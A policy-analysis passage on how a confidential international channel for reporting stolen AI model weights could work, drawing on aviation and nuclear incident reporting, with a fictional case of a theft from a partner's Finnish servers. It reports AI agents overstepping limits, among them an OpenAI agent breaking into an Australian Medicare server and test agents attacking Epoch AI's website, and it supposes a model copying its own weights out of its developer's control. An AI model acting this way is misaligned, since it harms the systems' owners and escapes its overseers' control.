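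The current terms are in FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). Each form has a strip that identifies the sender. NASA stamps it, returns it as a receipt and keeps no copy. The FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone. If it learns of a violation some other way, it can still record it, but it will not fine the person or suspend the licence if all of these conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent
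- it involved no crime or accident, and did not reveal a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the same person in violation in the previous five years
- the person can prove that the report went to NASA within 10 days of when he learned of the violation, or should have learned of it

Only those who file can get the waiver, so a pilot cannot rely on other people's reports. Because of the words "should have learned", a person gains no extra time by failing to look. NASA has received more than 2.3 million reports in 50 years and now usually gets over 10,000 a month. It has sent out more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. The FAA states that nobody has ever breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management. The scheme has had both immunity and an independent host almost from the start, so it is unclear from the record which matters more.

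The aviation scheme's immunity would be difficult to copy. Pilots value it because the FAA can ground them, but no American regulator can take away a developer's licence for losing its weights. A state could offer to waive fines under its AI law, but the law does not require developers to report most thefts, so they have little to fear. The aviation scheme also excludes crimes, and the theft of weights is a crime. NASA passes reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA with the names still attached.

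Anonymity would be weaker as well. NASA received 8,846 reports in February 2026, 4,695 of them from airline and air taxi pilots, and a single pilot is hard to identify among so many. If six companies filed two reports a year between them, readers could often guess the source. The independent host would be easier to copy. A developer might tell a trusted body that cannot regulate it something it would not tell the AI Office or a state attorney general.

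### How OpenAI's report was received in Australia

OpenAI told Services Australia about the Medicare break-in on 10 September, at least 29 days after OpenAI's security team recorded it. It wrote to an address meant for security tips from the public. In the email, OpenAI explained how the agent had made the server carry out its instructions, said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, and offered a briefing.

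Staff found the email almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and that day they took the portal offline and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the digital intelligence agency. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it on 19 September. OpenAI was responsible for four weeks of the delay, and nine more days passed inside the government. A named recipient who expected such reports would have saved at least some of that time.

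The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said 84 days passed between the break-in and the email, which he called "way too long". OpenAI said it had spent the time since August "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A government task force is considering, among other things, whether the company committed a crime.

Much of the anger was about OpenAI's delay and its choice of inbox, which gives other companies a reason to report sooner. But the criminal question would have come up even if OpenAI had reported immediately. The government could ask it only because of that report, since Services Australia had noticed nothing in almost three months, so a company lawyer who studied the case might well advise saying less.

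The case also counts in favour of voluntary reporting, because OpenAI disclosed something that nobody outside the company appears to have known. But OpenAI was responsible for the break-in, and anyone else who found the flaw could still have exploited it. A developer whose own weights were stolen could more easily persuade itself that it had no duty to warn anyone. OpenAI did not tell the public about the 2023 intrusion into its staff forum.

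The Hugging Face breach became public faster. After Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI had little to gain from silence and admitted its role before the end of the month. The two cases differ in too many ways to prove that outside knowledge sped up disclosure, but a developer whose weights are copied quietly faces no such pressure to report the theft.

On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, together with six cases. According to press coverage quoted by an Australian official, it would publish cases that were ready within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Tom's Hardware reported in *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* that cases affecting an outside party go on a "Slow Track", for which the company promises an initial notice as soon as possible. The Medicare case was not among the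 six, although OpenAI had known about it for at least five weeks. A slower track is reasonable because announcing a flaw before its owner has fixed it invites other intruders, but it gives the loosest deadline to the incidents that outsiders most need to hear about. The framework covers misbehaviour by models, so theft by a person would presumably fall outside it.

The Australian government wanted control over publication too. The minister's staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach first, and the agency's security chief planned to ask the company to promise not to publish anything without mutual agreement. ITDB members already have a rule that a State should not publish another's data without its consent, but OpenAI and Australia had to negotiate publication terms during the incident.

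### Governments as reporters

Even if a developer reports a theft to its government, the government may not tell other countries. Telling them could expose an intelligence source, and the government may prefer to keep watching the thief, who may lead investigators to his other targets if he doesn't know that anyone has noticed.

A government has reasons both to report a theft of model weights and to stay silent, because the victim is a private company. Admitting that a company lost its weights is less embarrassing than admitting that a state laboratory lost its uranium. But the information came from the company, which may have shared it on condition that it not be named. The government may also regard the company as a national asset, and some of the foreign governments reading the report may be its customers. If developers have no duty to report thefts, officials may also have little to pass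 on. That could change in the United States, where a rule likely to take effect in early 2027 will require larger companies in critical sectors, including information technology, to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026).

Any country with a hospital may lose a radioactive source, so every ITDB member may one day have an incident to report. Few countries are home to a frontier AI developer, and the United States would supply most of the theft reports in a channel for stolen weights. Most other members would have no thefts to report, but they could contribute other information, such as the discovery of a copy of the weights on a local server or the arrest of someone trying to sell them. American officials would have to believe that this information justified the risk of disclosing thefts.

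The record of AIS suggests they would be cautious. The number of federal agencies taking part fell from 52 in 2020 to 18 in 2024. CISA officials said some agencies would share only with other federal agencies and kept their data out of the pool that companies could read. That data consisted of technical indicators with the source removed, and most readers of the pool were American, though outside the federal government. Telling dozens of foreign governments that an American company's best model had been stolen would require much more willingness to share.

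### When the thief is a member

The ITDB's founders had smugglers in mind, but most of the incidents governments report to it result from carelessness and petty theft. Couriers who misdeliver radioactive capsules and gangs that steal vans have no access to the portal, but an intelligence service that steals model weights might have access through its government.

If a government in the channel had stolen the weights, it would learn from the victim's report that the victim had noticed the theft and which stolen account or software flaw they had found. It could also work out what the victim had missed. Reports of thefts by others would show it weak points at companies it may not have tried yet. It could file misleading reports too.

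The number of readers makes this worse. Suppose each reader independently had a 1% chance of being the thief or passing the report to him. A report to ten governments would then reach the thief about one time in ten, and a report to 144, the number that can read an ITDB report from a fellow member, about three times in four. The 1% is only an illustration, but a victim who trusts each reader fairly well can still have good reason not to report to all of them.

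Keeping suspects out of the channel would be hard because the victim often doesn't know who did it in the first days after a theft, when a warning is most useful. Friendly governments also spy on one another. A country shut out of the channel would take its exclusion as an accusation, and a criminal group might be keeping a stolen copy there.

Supporters of a broad channel can answer that governments that distrust each other already share nuclear incident data. Georgia and Russia both belong to the ITDB, and Georgia reported its 2006 uranium seizure to the database despite their dispute over the case. Governments also join even though inspectors read the reports.

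The example gives only limited support for voluntary reporting, because Georgia filed almost a year late and most members file nothing in a given year. ITDB members also have little to gain from reading about each other's security lapses. They all fear nuclear terrorism, and a government with a nuclear arsenal makes its own uranium and has no use for a radioactive capsule from a stolen van. But members of a channel for AI weights may want the stolen weights for themselves. The closest nuclear parallel is a stolen design for a weapon or for enrichment, but the ITDB takes reports of missing material, not missing designs.

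The case for voluntary reporting does hold for thefts that no government wants. For example, a criminal gang might steal a model that can break into hospital computer systems, an employee might post weights online, or a model might copy itself out of its developer's control. The United States and China have announced a channel for AI incidents despite their rivalry, which suggests that they see some common dangers. A wide membership that includes rivals would be useful for these thefts, because the thief would probably not be a member who could read the reports.

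For thefts by states, the response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed hacking group, is a better precedent than the ITDB. Information about the group went to 80 countries, so governments can warn one another about a hostile state on a large scale. But the group had targeted all of those countries, and each had its own networks to protect. Far fewer countries have frontier weights to lose, so a warning about a state that steals them would go to many fewer governments.

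## Designing a confidential channel for weight theft, step by step

A warning about stolen weights would have to reach companies as well as governments, and one of those governments might be the thief. Nobody appears to have published a plan for a channel that could do this, so any design has to be inferred from the ITDB's record and from proposals for related problems, mostly AI systems that misbehave.

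### The nearest proposals

The most detailed of these is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a draft from an alliance of more than 120 organizations including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes a confidential system modelled on NASA's aviation reports and run so that no single company controls its findings. Members would report when an AI system breaks into someone else's system, exposes confidential information or keeps probing a target after its operator suspects it lacks permission, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). These criteria would not cover an employee who copies weights onto a disk. The draft also offers no legal protection to companies that report, and Cybersecurity Dive notes that OpenAI and Anthropic do not belong to the alliance.

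Among governments, Singapore has come closest to proposing an ITDB for AI. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggests that interested countries agree on categories of incident and what to record, then test secure ways of exchanging reports (EconoTimes, *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports*, 2026). They would decide on anything larger after the trial. The IAEA began similarly, with a form and a list of names. But Wong's pilot would cover failures that governments and businesses encounter when using AI, and a user would rarely know that someone had copied the weights. Finland and Norway, which hosted the meeting where he spoke, promised expert talks but gave no timetable, and did not say that anyone had accepted the pilot.

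Wong had also endorsed a call in September for United Nations members to consider an international institution for frontier AI. Such an institution would be the natural counterpart of the IAEA, but EconoTimes mentions no plan for it to record thefts.

American proposals are mostly domestic. The Federation of American Scientists has suggested a voluntary federal hub for AI incidents, modelled on aviation reporting and the public list of known software flaws. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) supports reporting safety information to trusted people in government and industry. The information sharing centre in the White House's AI Action Plan might suit theft warnings better, but in February 2026 a federal official could not say when it would be finished (Nextgov, *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, 2026).

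The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes information sharing, which is continuous, mutual and dependent on trust, from incident reporting, which notifies an authority about one defined event, usually because a law requires it. The ITDB combines the two, since an incident prompts each report but members file by choice and read one another's reports. The Forum warns that companies will limit what they share if taking part exposes them to reporting duties. The rules of a weights channel should therefore state that a filing neither triggers a legal duty to report nor satisfies one, and the laws that impose those duties would need the same provision.

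### Who reports

Only governments file reports to the ITDB, and their points of contact can forward what licence holders must report to the regulator. An equivalent official for AI might have very little to forward. No American federal law requires AI developers to report security incidents, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an analysis of the US–China channel in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. In China, several agencies share oversight of AI, and no central body is responsible for AI safety.

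A government step also costs time. OpenAI's email about the Medicare break-in took nine days to reach the Australian prime minister's office.

Developers could file directly with the secretariat instead. The warning would arrive sooner, but a government might object to a company sending foreigners details of a break-in that the government's agents were still watching. The channel would also need reports from governments, because intelligence services may discover a theft before the developer does.

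A reasonable compromise is for the developer to send one form to both the secretariat and its national contact at the same time. The contact would then have 24 hours to ask for a delay. Governments, cloud companies and hosting sites could also file reports. Reports would go through the country where the developer has its headquarters, because the place of the theft means little when a Canadian company's weights are on a Finnish server and the thief is somewhere else.

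### What counts

Most of the ITDB's types have a rough equivalent for weights, but the tests have to change because nothing physical goes missing.

| Incident | Nearest ITDB type | Suggested test |
|---|---|---|
| Completed theft | Theft | Logs or a recovered copy show that someone took the weights without permission |
| Attempt | Attempted theft | The intruder reached a system that stores weights, or held a login that opened one |
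| Suspected copying | Missing | Somebody opened the files, or data left the system, and the developer cannot explain it |
| Leak | None | Someone with lawful access released the weights, on purpose or by mistake |
| Loss by a partner | Theft or loss | A cloud company or customer lost its copy; one joint report |
| False claim of sale | Scam or fraud | Someone offers weights that the developer has checked and found to be fake |
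| Copying by an AI system | None | A model copied weights, its own or another's, without permission |

The test for attempts affects the channel's workload most, because without it every password guess would qualify for reporting. Distillation and deliberate open release are excluded for the reasons given earlier.

Suspected copying is harder to judge than a missing radioactive capsule, which shows up in an inventory, because an odd log entry may have an innocent explanation. The secretariat could ask for an update after six months and close the case if the developer had found nothing more.

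SAFE's draft contains a rule worth borrowing: "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." An engineer who takes weights home to finish some work has still exposed them to theft.

### Sorting by intent and by capability

The ITDB sorts incidents into three groups by intent, and a channel for weight theft could use the same groups almost unchanged. They would not be very informative, though, because most weight thefts would probably fall in the undetermined group, as most thefts of radioactive sources do. For the first few weeks, the stolen model's capabilities matter more than the incident's group.

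Nuclear practice already rates a source's danger separately from intent, using categories for danger and groups for intent. For weights, the Frontier Model Forum already has a list of "capabilities of concern", which includes help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking and acting autonomously. The developer could mark the ones its own tests had found. An unexplained theft of a model that can break into hospital networks would then get attention before the confirmed sale of an obsolete one. But developers would be grading their own models, and some would have a commercial reason to grade them too low, or even too high.

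The form could also record the thief's apparent skill on RAND's scale of attackers, but this would give investigators a lower limit at most, because a capable thief need not use his full skill. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relays a Financial Times report, which Reuters could not verify, that the two companies are at or just below RAND's security level 3. A state could steal weights from a company at that level without revealing its best methods.

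### Turning the form around

In the ITDB, every participant sees the date and place of an incident in Part 1, but a government can restrict access to the account of what happened in Part 2. A channel for weight theft should restrict the date and place and share the account instead. There are so few developers that the date and country might be enough to identify the victim, and other developers need to know how the thief got in to protect themselves.

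A weights form should therefore put the method, the type, the intent group and the model's dangerous abilities in Part 1, which every member could read. Part 2 would hold the developer's name, the model, the dates and the internet addresses that received the file. The ITDB restricts Part 2 either entirely or not at all. A developer needs to choose who can read each entry, so that the police in one country can learn the developer's name while its competitors learn only the addresses to search for in their logs.

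The alternative is a small group whose members read every report. It would be simpler and quicker, but it would exclude most of the countries where a stolen copy might turn up.

Competitors also need a rule about what they may do with a report. The ITDB reserves its data for official use, which means little to a company. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement is a better template because it lists the permitted uses, such as detecting threats, planning responses and fixing weaknesses. Under a similar rule, a company could use a report to repair its own servers but not to tell customers that a competitor had lost its weights.

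A thief whose government belongs to the channel would still learn from Part 1 that somebody had noticed the method. The developer should be able to briefly delay Part 1 while investigators watch the thief, although this would leave other companies exposed.

### A deadline that fits an intrusion

The IAEA can tolerate late reports because it has a separate emergency system for urgent warnings. Nothing equivalent exists for weights, so this channel would have to send those warnings itself. An intruder can switch network addresses, so the ones already identified may be useless within days.

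SAFE would give companies four business days to report a theft. A company that discovered one on Friday 4 December 2026 would have until the following Thursday, three days after a 72-hour deadline would have passed. SAFE also calls for a public account within 30 days, when appropriate, and a report on repairs within 90 days.

Speed conflicts with accuracy. The Frontier Model Forum argues that if a deadline assumes the analysis is finished, the reports will be unreliable or the burden unrealistic. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said in The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency* that some governments want a deep analysis and others want to know at once. OpenAI promised Singapore immediate notice once it was confident that an incident had occurred, but it gave no deadline, and becoming confident can take weeks. Its review of its agents' past behaviour covered 50 petabytes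 of data, 50,000 times the size of the one-terabyte model described earlier.

The two-part form can satisfy both kinds of reader. Part 1 and the addresses would be due 72 hours after the developer had reasonable grounds for suspicion, with no penalty for honest mistakes. The rest of Part 2 would be due after 30 days. The secretariat would need someone on duty at all hours to read reports as they arrive.

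### Who hosts it

The IAEA's nuclear security office runs the ITDB, but the agency's inspectors also read the reports. That arrangement would probably not work for stolen weights. If the host should have no power to punish, as NASA has none in aviation, then the EU's AI Office and the state agencies in California, New York and Illinois could not run the channel, and probably neither could any other body that can impose fines.

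The remaining candidates all have drawbacks. A government AI institute has the technical staff, but it belongs to one country. An industry body has developers' trust but not governments'. A foundation or a small new secretariat, along the lines SAFE proposes, would start without staff or a reputation. Any host needs legal protection in place before the first report arrives. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* describes a new American council for government and industry that lacks its predecessor's legal protections. Errol Weiss, the security chief of the health sector's information-sharing centre, said legal exposure keeps companies from discussing sensitive incidents.

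A host without legal powers cannot check what a developer reports. The research organization GovAI wants independent investigations of serious incidents, and someone to make sure that developers fix the problems. Those are reasonable aims, but they belong with a regulator, who would have to learn of the theft outside the confidential channel.

The host would also be a target for theft, because its files would describe the security weaknesses of perhaps ten companies that intelligence services want to break into. The ITDB has kept its reports since 1995, but a weights channel should keep only Part 1 for analysis and delete the sensitive entries in Part 2 once the case is closed, much as NASA returns the strip that identifies a pilot. If new evidence appeared later, the host could reopen the case only if the developer had kept its own copy.

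### One theft, four readers

Suppose Canada has only one frontier developer, the fictional company Tamarack. On Tuesday 9 March 2027, a partner that runs Tamarack's newest model on servers in Finland notices strange traffic. An intruder has used a flaw in a remote-management tool to copy the model's 640-gigabyte weight file over eight nights, taking 80 gigabytes a night to stay below the partner's alarm limit. The model is very good at finding software flaws. Nobody knows who the intruder is.

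Tamarack files Part 1 and the addresses on Thursday and completes Part 2 later. It puts two governments on its list, the Finnish and the Dutch, because the file went to a Dutch server.

| Entry | What Tamarack writes | Rival developer | Governments on the list | Other member governments | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Part 1** | | | | | |
| Case code | K7Q4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Type | Theft from a partner | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only in a later total |
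| Intent | Undetermined | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dangerous abilities | Offensive hacking | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Method | Flaw in a remote-management tool; nightly copying below the alarm limit | Yes | Yes | Yes | The flaw, once its maker has fixed it |
| **Part 2** | | | | | |
| Developer and model | Tamarack, newest model | No | Yes | No | No |
| Dates and place | 28 February to 7 March, Finland | No | Yes | No | No |
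| Receiving addresses | Three, one of them Dutch | Security staff only | Yes | No | No |

The case code is random because readers could work out from a running number how many reports came before it. The ITDB's serial numbers begin with the year and month of recording, which would reveal too much here.

A rival in California finds the same tool on two of its servers, switches it off and searches its logs for the three addresses. It can do this without knowing who the victim was, though its staff may guess. Dutch police seize the server and find pieces of the file, which helps to identify the thief. A government that is not on the list can check its own ministries for the faulty tool. If that government ordered the theft, it learns that its method is no longer secret.

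In May, the tool's maker releases a fix and a warning that does not mention model weights. The public sees nothing else until the channel publishes its totals. If a criminal then offers the model for sale, Tamarack moves the case to Group I and can widen its list, because a seller threatens countries that a spy might leave alone.

### The small-numbers problem

The ITDB has recorded an average of about 140 incidents a year since 1993, but its serious cases are nearly as rare as weight thefts might be. In 2023 only six incidents were probably related to trafficking or malicious use, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA reports 4243 nuclear trafficking incidents since 1993*. The IAEA can publish that figure without revealing which countries were involved because 31 countries reported incidents that year, and any of the 145 participants might have.

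A victim of weight theft would have far fewer other developers to hide among. Suppose there are ten frontier developers, six in the United States, two in China, one in France and one in Canada. Three of them lose weights in a year, each is equally likely to be a victim, and the channel publishes a table by country. A "1" beside Canada would identify Tamarack, the only Canadian developer, and a "2" beside China would identify both Chinese companies. There are 120 possible sets of three victims. Of these, 64 include the French or the Canadian company, and another 6 consist of both Chinese companies and an American one. The table therefore exposes at least one victim in 70 of the 120 cases, or 58%. With two thefts a year, the chance is 40%. Over five years with three thefts a year, it is about 99%.

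Country counts could also help identify victims in larger countries. A count of two victims in the United States would leave six candidates, each with a one in three chance of being a victim.

Leaving countries out of the published figures would not be enough to hide the victims. If the figures showed three thefts worldwide and there were only ten developers, each would have a 30% chance of being a victim. A journalist could telephone all ten, whereas nobody could telephone every hospital and radiography firm in 145 countries. If seven developers truthfully denied a theft, the other three would be identified. Members would therefore have to agree never to confirm or deny a theft, even if they had never suffered one. A company that had lost nothing would find that rule hard to keep when its customers were worried.

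**Multi-year totals** are the best of the usual remedies. At two or three thefts a year, a five-year total would be 10 to 15, enough that most of the developers could be among the victims and nobody could tie a theft to a particular month. The drawback is that a first total covering 2027 to 2031 would not appear until 2032 and could not show whether thefts were rising within the period. The periods must not overlap, and the channel must not publish a running total every year as the IAEA does, because subtracting one total from the next would reveal each year's thefts. A five-year table by country would still identify Tamarack.

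Statistical offices often replace small numbers with a phrase such as "fewer than five". In a table of weight thefts, every number would be small. The channel would also have to hide the zeros, because if every country except Canada showed zero, readers could identify the victim. With the zeros hidden, readers couldn't tell whether a country had no thefts or four.

The channel could also include attempts and near misses in its total. If each developer reported 15 attempts and near misses a year, the total would be about 153, close to the ITDB's, and the three thefts would be 2% of it. But readers could not tell whether a rise to 170 came from more break-ins or from one company counting more carefully, as happened to the ITDB when a single State changed its practice in 2006. A breakdown by type would show the thefts separately. Near misses are still worth collecting, because members can learn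 from them and reporting them causes little embarrassment.

It would make more sense to publish warnings about particular weaknesses as soon as someone had fixed them, without naming the victim or giving an incident count, and to publish one worldwide total every five years. A developer could agree to earlier publication. Lehane told reporters that OpenAI already lets organizations affected by its agents decide whether to be named, and publishes a general account if they decline.

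Outsiders would then have no figures to judge the channel by for its first five years. An independent reviewer who could read everything and publish an opinion would partly make up for this, though the public would have to trust the reviewer as well as the host.

### The same theft under three other models

Governments are moving towards mandatory reports to a regulator. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) observes that companies now decide how, when and what to report, and that governments are demanding change. Australia has accepted all 18 recommendations of a review that followed the Medicare break-in. *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents* (UA.News) reports that these include considering whether to require notices within set times, and that the country will also set up an AI safety regulator. In the United States, Trump's AI task force is not a regulator,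 but *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that it said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and that it put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing the process.

Mandatory reporting would bring in the report that Tamarack might prefer not to write. Supporters point to the gaps left by voluntary reporting and narrow laws. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) uses the Hugging Face breach to argue for better information-sharing requirements. California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI notified the EU, but the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation or a routine way of passing the lessons to other developers.

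The main objection to a duty to report is that it gives companies a reason to look less hard for thefts. GovAI's answer is to specify what data developers must preserve and to pilot legal protection for early, candid reports. A preservation rule would stop a company from deleting its logs, but the company could still leave them unread. Legal protection is difficult to combine with punishment, and Australia is also considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm. A national regulator would in any case leave most of Tamarack's problem unsolved, because Canadian officials would know about the theft while the rival in California and the police in the Netherlands might hear nothing. Compulsory national reports would be a good source for an international channel, as they are for the ITDB, but they could not replace it.

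An industry-only exchange already exists. Six companies (Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) share information through the Frontier Model Forum. The exchange covers threats of unauthorized access to models, including likely culprits and methods of attack. The Forum reports that the first year led to concrete safety and security improvements at member firms, but doesn't say how many or what they were. For the California rival, this exchange would be as useful as the hypothetical channel and perhaps faster, since security staff who know one another can talk without filling out a form.

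But Tamarack and the Chinese developers do not belong to it. Neither do governments, so nobody in the exchange could seize the Dutch server, though the Forum is exploring what it might share with governments. An exchange like this is probably the most realistic place to start, with a few governments added later for the thefts that need police.

Prompt public disclosure removes the small-numbers problem because the victim's identity is no longer secret. It also reaches every country and researcher at once. Neely (2026) argues for it in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, citing an episode in October when AI agents that the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs was testing attacked the website of the research group Epoch AI. Both organizations published full accounts, though no regulator required it. Neely concedes that two reports are little evidence, but he argues that the certainty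 that the other would publish disciplined each side.

Weight theft usually lacks a second party with a reason to disclose it. The thief will not publish, and the partner in Finland has its own reputation to protect. Disclosure in the first days would also prompt the thief to move his copy, confirm to buyers that it was genuine, and point other intruders to an unrepaired flaw. Most of these objections weaken once the flaw is fixed, and they almost disappear if the weights appear online for anyone to download. At that point the people who most need the information are outside the channel, and the developer should no longer be able to keep its report confidential.
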